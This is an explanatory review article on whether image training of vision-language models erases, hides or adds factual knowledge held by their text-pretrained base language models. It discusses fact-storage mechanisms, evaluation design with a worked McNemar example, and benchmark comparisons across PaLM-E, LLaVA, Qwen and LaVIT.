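# Does Image Training Overwrite or Enhance the Factual Knowledge of a Text-Pretrained Language Model?

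## What would it mean for image training to overwrite or add to a model's facts?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Predicting text well takes factual knowledge as well as grammar. For example, a model that gives "Seattle" a high probability after "The Space Needle is in the city of" has stored the building's location. Large models store a very large number of such facts in their weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Researchers test this knowledge with closed-book questions, which are factual questions that a model must answer from its weights, without a document.

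A vision-language model takes in images and text and writes text. Developers usually build one by connecting a finished text-only model, the base language model, to a network that processes images, then training it further on pictures and text together. Image training means all of this further training, from captioning to question answering. Visual instruction tuning is the part that uses questions and answers about pictures, and it is usually short and comes late in development.

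This further training often changes the weights that hold the facts. New examples could damage old facts, and in severe cases this is called catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities after training on new data. New examples could also add facts, since captions name buildings, animals and dishes and often state something about them. Both effects are hard to identify from a test score, partly because of how developers build these models.

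### From picture to answer

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of the usual design as functions applied in turn. The vision encoder turns an image into a list of vectors, one for each square patch. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model that appears in much of the research on this subject, the encoder takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and divides them into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. This gives 576 patches, each with a vector of 1,024 numbers.

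Next comes the projector, a small trained layer that maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's input space. A language model converts every token of text to a vector before doing anything else. In LLaVA-1.5 that vector has 4,096 numbers, so the projector is a two-layer network with 1,024 numbers going in and 4,096 coming out, as the set-up in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) lays out. The language model then processes the projected patches and the words of the question as one sequence and predicts the answer token by token. For an image x, a question q and an answer a:

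$$V = E(x), \qquad Z = P(V), \qquad p(a \mid x, q) = f(a \mid Z, \mathrm{emb}(q))$$

Here E is the vision encoder, P the projector, f the language model, and emb the language model's own table of token vectors.

Image training takes many triples of image x, question q and answer a, and adjusts the model's weights to make the right answers more probable by minimising the average of −log p(a | x, q). This loss is computed only on text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) computed it only on the model's replies when training the original LLaVA, so the model never had to predict the image or the question. The loss has no term for keeping facts the model already knew, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, so training will make a weight change that improves captions even if it harms that fact.

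Developers can freeze any of the three parts, holding its weights fixed while the others train. Liu and colleagues kept the encoder frozen throughout. They first trained the projector alone on about 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained the projector and language model together on 158,000 instruction-reply examples. According to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), developers still usually freeze the encoder and language model while aligning the projector, then update every weight during instruction tuning.

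The scale of training has changed a great deal. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) gives figures for Qwen3-VL, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba: about 67 billion tokens for the projector-only stage and roughly 2.1 trillion for the three later stages, in which every weight trains. In *Molmo2*, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) skipped the frozen stage and updated all three parts from the start, each at its own learning rate. Lee and colleagues instead joined a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, and trained only a projector with 50 million parameters.

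Image training can't erase or add text facts if the language model's weights are frozen. A question with no image never passes through the encoder or the projector, so the unchanged language model gives the same answers as before. Overwriting becomes possible when image training also updates the language model's weights, and Lee and colleagues note that most current vision-language models are trained by updating the encoder and the language model together.

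Every example in image training also includes text that is new to the model, and other models write much of that text. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's questions and answers from captions and object coordinates, without access to the pictures. Kimi K3, which can take images, wrote the training conversations for Lee and colleagues. The Qwen Team assembled a large set of examples about landmarks, animals, food and other recognisable things, and replaced sparse captions with longer machine-written ones that name and describe the main entity (a particular person, place, work or thing that facts are about). A model that learns a new fact from such training may have learned it from the text, and might have learned it even with every picture blanked out.

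Researchers can test the effect of images by blanking them out. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compared matched training runs that used either real images or padding. Average scores across 15 text benchmarks were close at every model size, although the runs with real images did better in coding, general understanding and commonsense reasoning. Those models received images early in pretraining, so the result does not directly apply to a finished text model that is trained on images later. The same design would work there, and without a similar control, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the images from that of the new text.

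### Where a language model keeps its facts

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known account of how language models store facts. It studied GPT-2 XL, a text-only model with 1.5 billion parameters. Like nearly all language models, GPT-2 XL is a transformer, a stack of layers that each combine attention with a feed-forward layer. Attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it, while the feed-forward layer processes each token separately.

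Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as one about the Space Needle. In the first run, the experimenters leave the model alone and record every internal state. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for the entity's name, and the probability of "Seattle" drops. In the third, they keep the same noise but restore one internal state, at one token and one layer, to its value from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, that state helps to carry the fact.

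The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 factual statements. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the entity's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward layers' contribution peaked at 6.6 points and attention's at only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network take in a pattern that identifies the entity and output properties stored about it, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the position of the answer. Layer 15 is in the first third of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, and later papers tend to call such layers early. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, found matching activity at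 the tokens of the entity's name in the early layers of the base language models they examined.

Meng and colleagues also tried to change facts directly. They treated one feed-forward layer as a memory that returns a stored value for a given key, and used algebra to find a small change to one weight matrix that would attach a new value to an entity. On a test of 10,000 records, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, against 22.2% for the original. A change at one layer might override a fact that is also stored elsewhere, so this result is limited evidence about where facts are stored. But it does show that a small change to feed-forward weights is enough to replace an answer. Image training doesn't target individual facts this way, but it changes the same matrices when the language model is unfrozen.

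It is less certain how general the mechanism is. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) applied causal tracing to a second model, GPT-J, and found a similar pattern, with some extra attention activity in the earliest layers. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that Qwen-based models rely more on attention than on the feed-forward layers to recall facts. This matters here because many open vision-language models are built on Qwen models, so training that protects only the feed-forward layers might protect the wrong part of them.

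On either account a fact needs two things: stored content, and a path that the right question sets off. Image training could damage one and leave the other alone. (A picture of the Space Needle adds a further difficulty, since it contains no name tokens to set off the path.)

### Four things that can happen to a fact

Suppose a model answers a text-only question correctly before image training and incorrectly afterwards. Training may have erased the fact, or the weights may still store it even though the question no longer elicits it. If the answer instead goes from wrong to right, the model may have learned the fact from the new examples, or it may have held the fact all along and become better at using it. In each case, both explanations produce the same test score, so telling them apart takes further tests.

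| Outcome | Answer before → after | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact erased | right → wrong | No rephrasing, context or hint brings the answer back |
| Fact kept but not reached | right → wrong | The answer returns with a helpful context, a hint or time to reason |
| Kept fact used better | wrong → right | The base language model already gives the answer in a helpful context |
| New fact learned | wrong → right | The base language model fails even then, and the training data state the fact |

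Language models often hold facts they cannot produce, even without image training. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the point just before the answer and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as encoded if the model got more than half of its gradable answers right on either task. To count as knowing the fact, the model had to pass a harder test of four questions without the passage, which asked for each end of the fact in two wordings.

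By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25–33% without a reasoning step. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly.

Other probes test for knowledge that a model may have but fail to produce. *Inside-Out* (2025) found cases where a model ranks the correct answer above every wrong candidate but still fails to generate it in 1,000 attempts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies only the first token of the right answer and has the model complete it. As a control, it also supplies the starts of wrong answers of the same type, because a hint might help only by narrowing the model's guesses.

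Lee and colleagues found an especially clear case of a language model losing an ability without any change to its weights. They trained only the projector, on replies whose reasoning section was empty, and the combined model stopped reasoning before it answered. They restored the reasoning with reinforcement learning (training by reward) on mathematics problems shown as pictures, again training only the projector. Reasoning is a habit rather than a fact, but going by the figures of Calderon and colleagues, a model that stops reasoning before it answers will also fail to recall facts it still holds.

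A gain after image training may reflect better use of existing knowledge rather than new knowledge. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) examines this distinction. Most of the vision-language models in the study beat their base language models on text questions that depend on categories, such as a dog being a mammal. When asked directly about categories, such as whether a cat is an animal, the two groups performed about equally well in most cases. Qin and colleagues concluded that image training had improved the use of category knowledge but left the knowledge itself largely unchanged.

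Passing a single test is good evidence that a model holds a fact. Evidence that image training has erased a fact is weaker, even when the model fails every test, because some untried prompt might still have worked. Any claim of erasure therefore depends on how thoroughly someone looked for the fact.

### Comparing a model with its own base

The basic test compares a matched pair, meaning a vision-language model and the exact base language model its developers started from, on the same questions. The questions have to be text-only because the base language model cannot take an image. Scores on image benchmarks are no substitute, because much of such a score comes from text knowledge and the total doesn't show which part changed. Lee and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 the questions of MMMU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam with pictures, but withheld the pictures. It scored 42.3%, where guessing would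 give 12.2%. With the pictures it scored 56.8%.

It can be hard to find the exact text model that a vision-language model was built from. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes LLaVA-1.5 as built on Vicuna 1.5, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama 2. Venhoff and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5 with Llama-2-chat, a different chat model also fine-tuned from Llama 2, so the gap they measured for LLaVA-1.5 includes any difference between the two chat models. Qin and colleagues used Vicuna. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) required the exact weights from before and after image training, which left only three model families to choose from: Qwen-VL, Mistral with its vision-language version Pixtral, and LLaVA.

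Even a comparison with the exact base model may not isolate the effect of image training, because developers rarely do only image training between the two. Clark and colleagues made 10% of the first training stage text-only to preserve language ability. The Qwen Team mixed text-only data into the main stages and raised its share in the second trillion-token stage. It also made a third of its supervised fine-tuning examples text-only, and then fine-tuned the language model on text from a stronger teacher model. The largest Qwen3-VL beats its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks, but with that much added text, the result is very weak evidence about the effect of image training.

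Answer format can reverse a finding. Venhoff and colleagues asked Pixtral-12B questions about an entity in a picture, and asked its base model the same questions with the entity's name in text. The base model led by 41% to 36%, but when both models were told to reason step by step, with their weights unchanged, Pixtral led by 48% to 45%. Formatting habits can also make answers hard to extract. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) found that models with extra training on code would answer a simple question about a US president and then append a program.

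Apparent gains in knowledge can come from leaked test data. Image-training sets contain many public question-answering collections, and a model that has seen the questions will look as if it had learned the subject. Qin and colleagues ran this risk because they built their text questions from GQA, a popular visual question-answering set. As a control, they removed the written description of the scene and asked the questions alone. Most of the vision-language models then did little better than chance, so memorised answers could not explain the gains.

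The word "forgetting" also needs checking, because it may not refer to lost facts. *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhai, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an early and much-cited paper, tested whether LLaVA and three other systems could name the object or digit in pictures from four standard image-classification datasets. Nearly all did worse than their own vision encoders, so "forgetting" here meant classifying images less well than the encoder. The experiment included no text-only questions and no comparison with a base language model, so it is not evidence that the systems lost facts learned from text.

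### A worked example with 1,000 questions

Suppose we give a matched pair of models 1,000 closed-book questions with free-text answers. The base language model gets 600 right and the vision-language model gets 580, so average accuracy falls by only 2 points. Comparing the answers question by question shows that the vision-language model kept 540 of the 600 correct answers, lost 60, and gained 40 that the base had missed. Both models got the other 360 wrong. The vision-language model therefore lost 10% of the facts the base could state, but the 40 gains hid most of that loss in the average.

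Harmon and colleagues argue for this kind of count because one fact cannot replace another. For example, recalling one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They call right-to-wrong changes forgetting and wrong-to-right changes backward transfer, and report the two separately.

Is the drop from 600 to 580 more than noise? McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 100 questions whose result changed. If image training pushed answers in neither direction overall, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the 100 should split roughly evenly. The statistic is

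$$\chi^2 = \frac{(60-40)^2}{60+40} = 4.0$$

which gives p ≈ 0.046, just under the customary threshold of 0.05. An exact calculation on the same 100 changes gives p ≈ 0.057, just over it, so the honest verdict is borderline. Treating the two scores as if they came from two unrelated sets of questions would give p ≈ 0.36 and no sign of an effect at all.

The test has a blind spot, though. It looks for a net direction and takes no account of how many answers changed. Very different histories can end in the same score of 580:

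| Kept | Lost | Gained | Share of known facts lost | χ² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 20 | 0 | 3.3% | 20.0 | < 0.001 |
| 540 | 60 | 40 | 10% | 4.0 | 0.046 |
| 400 | 200 | 180 | 33% | 1.05 | 0.31 |

The model in the last row has lost a third of its facts, but its test result is not statistically significant, while the smallest loss in the table is the most significant. A study of overwriting therefore needs to report the number of lost answers alongside the p-value.

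Some answers will also change by chance rather than because of training. Evaluators often sample a model's answers at random from its predicted probabilities, and when they do, two runs of the same model disagree on some questions. Comparing two runs of the base language model shows how many changes to expect from sampling alone.

Multiple-choice questions also allow lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues correct for these by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses with equal probability among the options, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. If the 1,000 questions had four options each, about 133 of the base model's 600 correct answers would be luck, and about 56 of those would turn wrong afterwards by chance, accounting for nearly all of the 60 losses. But the same reasoning predicts 56 chance gains, and the example has only 40, so the guesses were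 probably not independent and the correction subtracts too many losses. With free-text answers, lucky guesses are rare enough that most of the 60 can count as real losses. The next step is to ask the vision-language model those 60 questions again, with context and hints, to see how many it then answers correctly.

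## How much text knowledge do models lose after image training?

Most published comparisons of a vision-language model with its base language model give average scores but not question-by-question counts like those in the worked example. The losses they report are therefore minimums.

The tests also differ in how much they depend on stored facts. TriviaQA (quiz questions) and Natural Questions (real Google searches) depend on them almost entirely when the model has no document to consult. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, tests both facts and reasoning, and a model can get some answers right by guessing. GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, requires hardly any facts. Much of the "forgetting" that researchers report after image training is lost arithmetic or reasoning ability, and very few of them have measured factual knowledge separately.

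### Closed-book facts

The most detailed figures on facts come from *PaLM-E* (2023), which describes a model for controlling robots that Google built from its text-only model PaLM. In the runs that matter here, image training could change every weight. Over half of the training examples came from WebLI, a large collection of web images with accompanying text. Less than a tenth came from robots, and only 0.5% were plain text, from Wikipedia. The researchers did this at three sizes and gave PaLM and PaLM-E the same 21 text-only tests, with one solved example in each prompt. In the table, each cell gives PaLM's score and then PaLM-E's. (PaLM-E's parameter counts are higher because they include the vision encoder.)

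| Text-only test | PaLM 8B → PaLM-E 12B | PaLM 62B → PaLM-E 84B | PaLM 540B → PaLM-E 562B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.5 → 10.1 | 72.7 → 31.8 | 81.4 → 74.6 |
| Natural Questions | 10.6 → 1.6 | 23.1 → 7.6 | 29.3 → 27.2 |
| WebQuestions | 12.6 → 3.4 | 19.8 → 7.9 | 22.6 → 21.8 |
| LAMBADA | 57.8 → 1.4 | 75.5 → 26.1 | 81.8 → 83.3 |
| Average of the 17 other tests, mostly multiple choice | 64.7 → 55.0 | 72.3 → 69.2 | 78.2 → 78.5 |

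The smallest PaLM-E model scored 79% lower on TriviaQA than the PaLM model it was built from, the middle one 56% lower and the largest 8% lower. Versions of PaLM-E with a frozen language model scored the same as PaLM, as expected, because training did not change their language weights.

The LAMBADA row suggests that image training damaged the smallest model's ability to produce free text of any kind. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, which a reader can work out from the passage itself, so stored facts matter little. The model's score still fell from 57.8 to 1.4. A model in that state will fail TriviaQA whether or not it still holds the facts, so the first column doesn't show that its facts were wiped out. TriviaQA scoring also requires the answer to match a reference exactly, so a model that now tends to write captions could lose points for its phrasing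 alone.

The largest model's result is easier to interpret. Its LAMBADA score rose slightly, so it could still write free text, but its TriviaQA score fell by 6.8 points. This is probably the best evidence in the literature that image training reduces a model's factual knowledge. The evidence isn't overwhelming, because scores fell by only 2.1 points on Natural Questions and 0.8 on WebQuestions, another closed-book set, and the 0.8-point drop could be chance. The study also didn't retest the failed questions with hints or context, so it is unknown whether the model had lost those facts or just couldn't retrieve them.

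In the last row of the table, the middle-sized model lost 40.9 points on TriviaQA but only 3.1 points on the 17 other tests. Judged by those 17 tests alone, it would seem almost unharmed by image training. Picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it, so a multiple-choice test can miss a large loss.

*More Than Seeing*, the study that trained matched models from scratch with either real images or blanks, reports much newer closed-book scores. Its largest model scored 57.9% on TriviaQA with real images and 56.7% with blanks, and 23.6% and 23.7% on Natural Questions. These gaps are smaller than the fluctuations within a single run. The model with real images scored 24.1% on Natural Questions after 175 billion training tokens, 19.6% after 225 billion and 23.6% at the end. Models trained with real images scored higher on TriviaQA at four of the six model sizes and on Natural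 Questions at three.

Including images from the start of training seems to have little effect on closed-book knowledge. But models trained this way have no base language model, so the result can't show whether image training damages facts that a model has already stored.

Other comparisons leave out closed-book facts. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses eight text tests and *Locate-then-Merge* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2025) uses seven, but none is a closed-book test with free-text answers. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) compares models on 14 text benchmarks, and the four it lists under "knowledge" are all multiple-choice exams. None of these studies used PopQA, which asks about both obscure and famous entities, or SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, though both would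 suit the purpose. The Qwen3.5-Omni report does include SimpleVQA, which asks short factual questions about pictures, but a base language model can't take that test.

### Exam knowledge

Exams give a partial view of facts, since a wrong answer may come from a missing fact, a reasoning slip or a misread question.

*Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) introduced Molmo, a family of open vision-language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Qin and colleagues cite it as a case where the base language model, Qwen2, did better than the vision-language model on text benchmarks such as MMLU. In Qin and colleagues' own experiments, however, a Molmo model was among those that gained most over their base on questions that depend on categories. Qin and colleagues describe the before-and-after evidence as a whole as mixed, with more of it pointing to harm.

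Ratzlaff and colleagues tested three versions of LLaVA, two built on the chat model Vicuna and one on Mistral. They took the language model out of each LLaVA and ran it through the same test software as the original language model, with the same prompts. This removes many of the formatting differences that can skew the comparison. They asked every question without examples or reasoning steps, except on GSM8K, where the prompt included eight worked examples.

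Yu and Ananiadou used the same test software and much the same method on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The table shows results from both studies. Each cell gives the base language model's score, then the LLaVA model's, in percent.

| Test | What it mostly measures | Mistral (Ratzlaff and colleagues) | Vicuna (Ratzlaff and colleagues) | Llama 3 (Yu and Ananiadou) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam knowledge | 59.0 → 57.8 | 48.6 → 51.9 | |
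| ARC-Easy | School science | 81.3 → 78.2 | 75.5 → 76.9 | 80.2 → 74.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | | | 52.0 → 42.8 |
| OpenBookQA | School science | 35.6 → 31.4 | 33.0 → 34.8 | 34.2 → 32.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 66.8 → 72.2 | 59.9 → 69.6 | 75.0 → 73.0 |
| PIQA | Everyday physics | | | 78.8 → 79.2 |
| HellaSwag | Likely next events | 66.0 → 59.7 | 56.5 → 56.0 | |
| WinoGrande | Resolving pronouns | 73.7 → 71.2 | 70.0 → 70.4 | |
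| RACE | Reading a passage | 46.1 → 44.6 | 41.6 → 43.3 | 44.6 → 42.2 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic reasoning | 39.5 → 32.8 | 20.1 → 16.8 | 75.6 → 55.2 |

The Mistral-based LLaVA's scores fell on every test except CommonsenseQA. The Vicuna-based model (LLaVA-1.6 in the table) held steady or improved on most tests. LLaVA-1.5, also built on Vicuna but trained on different image instructions, had similar results. Ratzlaff and colleagues concluded that the base language model mattered more than the image data.

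On MMLU, the test closest to factual knowledge in this group, Mistral's score fell 1.2 points after image training and Vicuna's rose about 3. Neither change looks like a large loss of facts. The largest change on any exam was Llama 3's 9.2-point drop on ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions that simple text-search methods got wrong. Mistral's ARC-Challenge score also fell in Yu and Ananiadou's tests, from 52.2 to 48.4. These questions require both science facts and reasoning, so we can't tell from the scores whether the models lost facts or reasoning ability.

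RACE questions are about a supplied passage, so a model can do well on them without knowing anything about the subject. Mistral and Llama 3 still lost 1.5 and 2.4 points there, so some of their decline on exams probably has nothing to do with stored facts. Small differences in the last column may also be chance. All of Yu and Ananiadou's scores are multiples of 0.2, which would fit samples of 500 questions per test, and at that size a 2-point change could easily be chance. The drops on ARC-Challenge and GSM8K are too big to explain that way.

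#### Newer models

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers did little to protect text ability. Newer commercial models show much smaller gaps. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, compares a model that takes text, images, audio and video with a close text-only relative. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the multimodal model scored 86.6 and the text-only model 89.3. For the versions that reason before answering, the scores were 88.8 and 91.4. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gaps were under a point.

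Qwen3.5-Omni is a more recent model of the same kind. Its larger version scored lower than Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct on three text tests: 85.9 against 86.8 on MMLU-Pro, a harder form of MMLU with more answer options; 94.2 against 94.3 on MMLU-Redux; and 83.9 against 85.9 on GPQA. Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct already handles images, since the report lists its scores on image tests even though it calls the model a "text-only counterpart". The comparison therefore mainly shows what happened when the Qwen Team added audio. Audio made up the largest part of Qwen3.5-Omni's main training stage, at about 2 trillion tokens, against just under 1 trillion each for images and text.

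Like Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5-Omni was trained with steps to preserve text ability. The team trained specialist teacher models for text tasks such as coding and reasoning, and trained the final model on their output. One stated aim was to avoid degrading any of the model's abilities. A gap of 1 or 2 points is therefore weak evidence of how much text ability the model would have lost to image training without these steps.

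Academic work on smaller models is closer to the old pattern, although the results vary. *LinguDistill* (2026) gave nanoVLM, a small open model, 4,000 more steps of ordinary image training and found consistent losses on text-only and language-heavy benchmarks. In *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026), by contrast, further training on selected image examples barely changed the text scores of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, with MMLU falling from 51.7 to 51.4 and GSM8K from 15.3 to 15.0. Both studies started from a model that had already been through image training, so neither can show how much text knowledge the models lost in the first round.

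### Arithmetic and reasoning

The losses are larger and more consistent on GSM8K. All three LLaVA models in Ratzlaff and colleagues' study got worse at it, including the two built on Vicuna, which did well on other benchmarks. Llama 3 went from solving about three-quarters of the problems to just over half.

That one test, GSM8K, has a large influence on the headline figures. Yu and Ananiadou report that Llama 3's average over seven language tests fell by 5.8 points, from 62.9 to 57.1. Without GSM8K, the average fell by 3.3 points. Half of the reported loss in language ability is therefore a loss in school arithmetic.

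A lower GSM8K score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost arithmetic ability. The problems take several steps, and models do much better when they write the steps out. A model that has recently been trained on short answers about pictures might stop writing them out. Lee and colleagues' GLM-5.2 stopped reasoning before it answered even though its own weights were frozen, which shows that this can happen without any loss of stored ability. Ratzlaff and colleagues, like Yu and Ananiadou, put worked examples in the prompt to encourage models to write out the steps, which should reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

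The newer models show the same tendency on a smaller scale. Qwen3.5-Omni's larger version trailed its comparison model by 1.8 points on problems from a student mathematics tournament, by 2.8 on olympiad problems and by 1.5 on a coding test. The gap was 1 point on one of the four exams that the report counts as knowledge, and smaller on the other three. *More Than Seeing* compared two runs that differed only in their images. Its largest model scored 52.4 on GSM8K with real images and 53.8 with blank ones, a gap small enough to be noise.

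Only score differences within one study are very informative, so scores from different papers can't be combined to fill in the missing comparisons. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 model scored 15.3 on GSM8K in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 16.7 in Ratzlaff and colleagues' tests. The larger model would normally do better, so the two groups must have run the test differently.

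### Do stronger base models lose more?

Ratzlaff and colleagues suggested that image training degrades stronger base language models more, because Mistral was better than Vicuna beforehand and fell further. That comparison covers only two models, but Llama 3 seems to add a third case. On GSM8K, Vicuna started at 20.1 and lost 3.3 points, Mistral started at 39.5 and lost 6.7, and Llama 3 started at 75.6 and lost 20.4.

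Percentage points are a poor measure here, because a model that solves 20% of the problems can lose at most 20 points. Vicuna lost 16% of its starting score, Mistral 17% and Llama 3 27%. The difference between Vicuna and Mistral, which was the original reason for the claim, nearly disappears on this test. On HellaSwag, however, Mistral lost a tenth of its score and Vicuna about a hundredth.

Llama 3 lost a larger share, but its strength may not be the reason. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3 and Mistral started with almost equal scores, 52.0 and 52.2, but Llama 3 lost more than twice as much. Something else about that model or its image training must have played a part.

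Other results point the opposite way. In PaLM-E, larger models lost a smaller share of their scores on every closed-book test, and the differences were very large. *VLMs vs. LLMs* (Marie, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-VL with Qwen2.5 on common text benchmarks and found that the vision-language model did better, especially at larger sizes. Marie notes that developers also add new text during this stage of training, so the gain may not come from the images at all. However, Yu and Ananiadou cite a 2023 study by Luo and colleagues of fine-tuning language models, in which larger models tended to forget more.

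*Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared vision-language models with their base language models on Basque text. The vision-language models scored considerably lower, even when 17% of the 173,000 training examples were text-only. The drop was largest for models built on Latxa, a language model already adapted to Basque. This fits the idea that models that start with more knowledge lose more, but knowledge from a late round of training might also be easier to lose. The study wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

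Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "stronger". In PaLM-E it means a bigger model from the same family, whereas Ratzlaff and colleagues compared models of about the same size that differed in how well they had been trained. It's possible that models lose less text knowledge if they are bigger but more if they are better trained at a given size. The only direct evidence on facts is about size. The largest PaLM-E kept 92% of its TriviaQA score, while the smallest kept 21%. Nobody has run the same closed-book questions on Vicuna, Mistral and Llama 3 before and after image training, although the weights of all three are public and the test would take little compute.

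## Why does image training harm text ability in some models and spare it in others?

After image training, the smallest PaLM-E model lost 79% of its TriviaQA score and the largest lost only 8%, while some recent models lost almost nothing on exams. Researchers have proposed several causes: training steps that move the weights too far, the odd text in image captions, and competition between images and text for the same weights. Released models differ in all of these at once, so comparing them can't show which cause matters.

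Controlled experiments change one thing at a time, but they have limits too. Most train a small model from scratch on text and images together, and few start from a model already trained on text. Most also measure perplexity (how badly a model predicts held-out text) rather than factual knowledge.

### Size of the weight updates

Training changes the weights in many small steps:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, u_t$$

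Here θ is the model's weights, u is the direction the training algorithm computes from the latest batch of examples, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step length. With a higher rate, the model learns the new task faster, but its weights also move further from the values that encoded the old facts.

*Unified Language-Vision Pretraining in LLM with Dynamic Discrete Visual Tokenization* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of this. The researchers built LaVIT from the text-only, 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. LaVIT learns to predict image tokens as well as words, so it can generate pictures. They let the language model's weights change, mixed plain text into the image training, and used MMLU to measure the damage to its text ability. The last column below, calculated from their scores, shows how much of the base model's margin over guessing survived. Guessing gives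 a score of 25 because MMLU questions have four options.

| Learning rate of the language model | Share of plain text | MMLU | Change | Margin over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base language model, LLaMA-7B | | 35.1 | | |
| 0.00015 | 66% | 27.1 | −8.0 | 21% |
| 0.00005 | 50% | 30.9 | −4.2 | 58% |
| 0.00005 | 66% | 33.6 | −1.5 | 85% |

With the same share of text, cutting the learning rate to a third reduced the drop in text score from 8.0 points to 1.5. The 8-point drop was most of the base model's margin above chance. Its score on the social-science questions fell from 38.3 to 25.7, about chance level.

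LLaMA's own training had used a learning rate of 0.0003, twice the one that did the damage. The lower rate was probably still harmful because developers usually reduce the rate as training goes on, so a finished model has reached its final weights through very small steps, and restarting with large steps moves it away from them.

A larger share of plain text also reduced the damage to text ability. At the lower learning rate, the model lost 4.2 points when half the training data was plain text and 1.5 points when two-thirds was. The plain text came from RedPajama, an open re-creation of LLaMA's training data, so the model was training on much the same material as in its original training. Developers who don't know what their base language model was trained on may get less benefit from adding text.

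These were single runs, and MMLU tests reasoning along with facts, so the table doesn't show how many facts LaVIT lost. More recent work suggests that strong training on a new skill can leave knowledge intact. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) started from a finished unified model, which reads and generates both text and images, and trained small add-on modules for particular styles and subjects. Three of the strongest settings shifted the model's image understanding but left its knowledge and language scores flat. One of the three taught it to draw line sketches, the hardest visual style in the study. Small add-on modules limit how much the model can change, though, so this is a gentler test than LaVIT's.

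### The text that comes with the pictures

Image training also changes the text a model is trained on. Captions are short and descriptive, unlike most of the web pages and books in a text-only training set. A model could get worse at ordinary text because it has learned to write captions, even if the images do no harm.

*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by training models from scratch. The models predict text token by token and generate images by removing noise in steps. A text-only model trained on 520 billion tokens of web text, and the others trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other material. The researchers then measured perplexity on two sets of held-out text: web pages from the same source as the training text, and Notes, an internal collection that resembles it less.

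Silent video with no accompanying text did the least harm. On the web pages, the model trained with it did slightly better than the text-only model. Captioned web images did the most harm. A mixture of video, captioned images and video labelled with actions did only slightly worse than text alone. On Notes the order was the same, but every mixture did worse than text alone, so even silent video may slightly reduce performance on unfamiliar kinds of text.

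Tong and colleagues then compared three sources of captions. They sampled 100,000 texts from each source and from the web text, used an embedding model to turn each one into a vector, and averaged the vectors for each collection. The cosine distance between two averages a and b is

$$d = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

and it is 0 when they point the same way. The captions that came with the web images were closest to the web text, at 0.196. Captions from the stock-photo company Shutterstock were at 0.215. Captions that a vision-language model had rewritten for the web images were furthest away, at 0.286. Text perplexity got worse as the distance grew, most clearly on Notes.

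Three points make a weak trend, and an average vector captures little of the variety within a collection. The most useful comparison is between the original and rewritten captions, because the pictures came from the same collection but the words were different. This points to the wording as the cause of the harm. There is a trade-off, though, because the rewritten captions gave better scores on questions about pictures, which is why many developers now use long machine-written captions.

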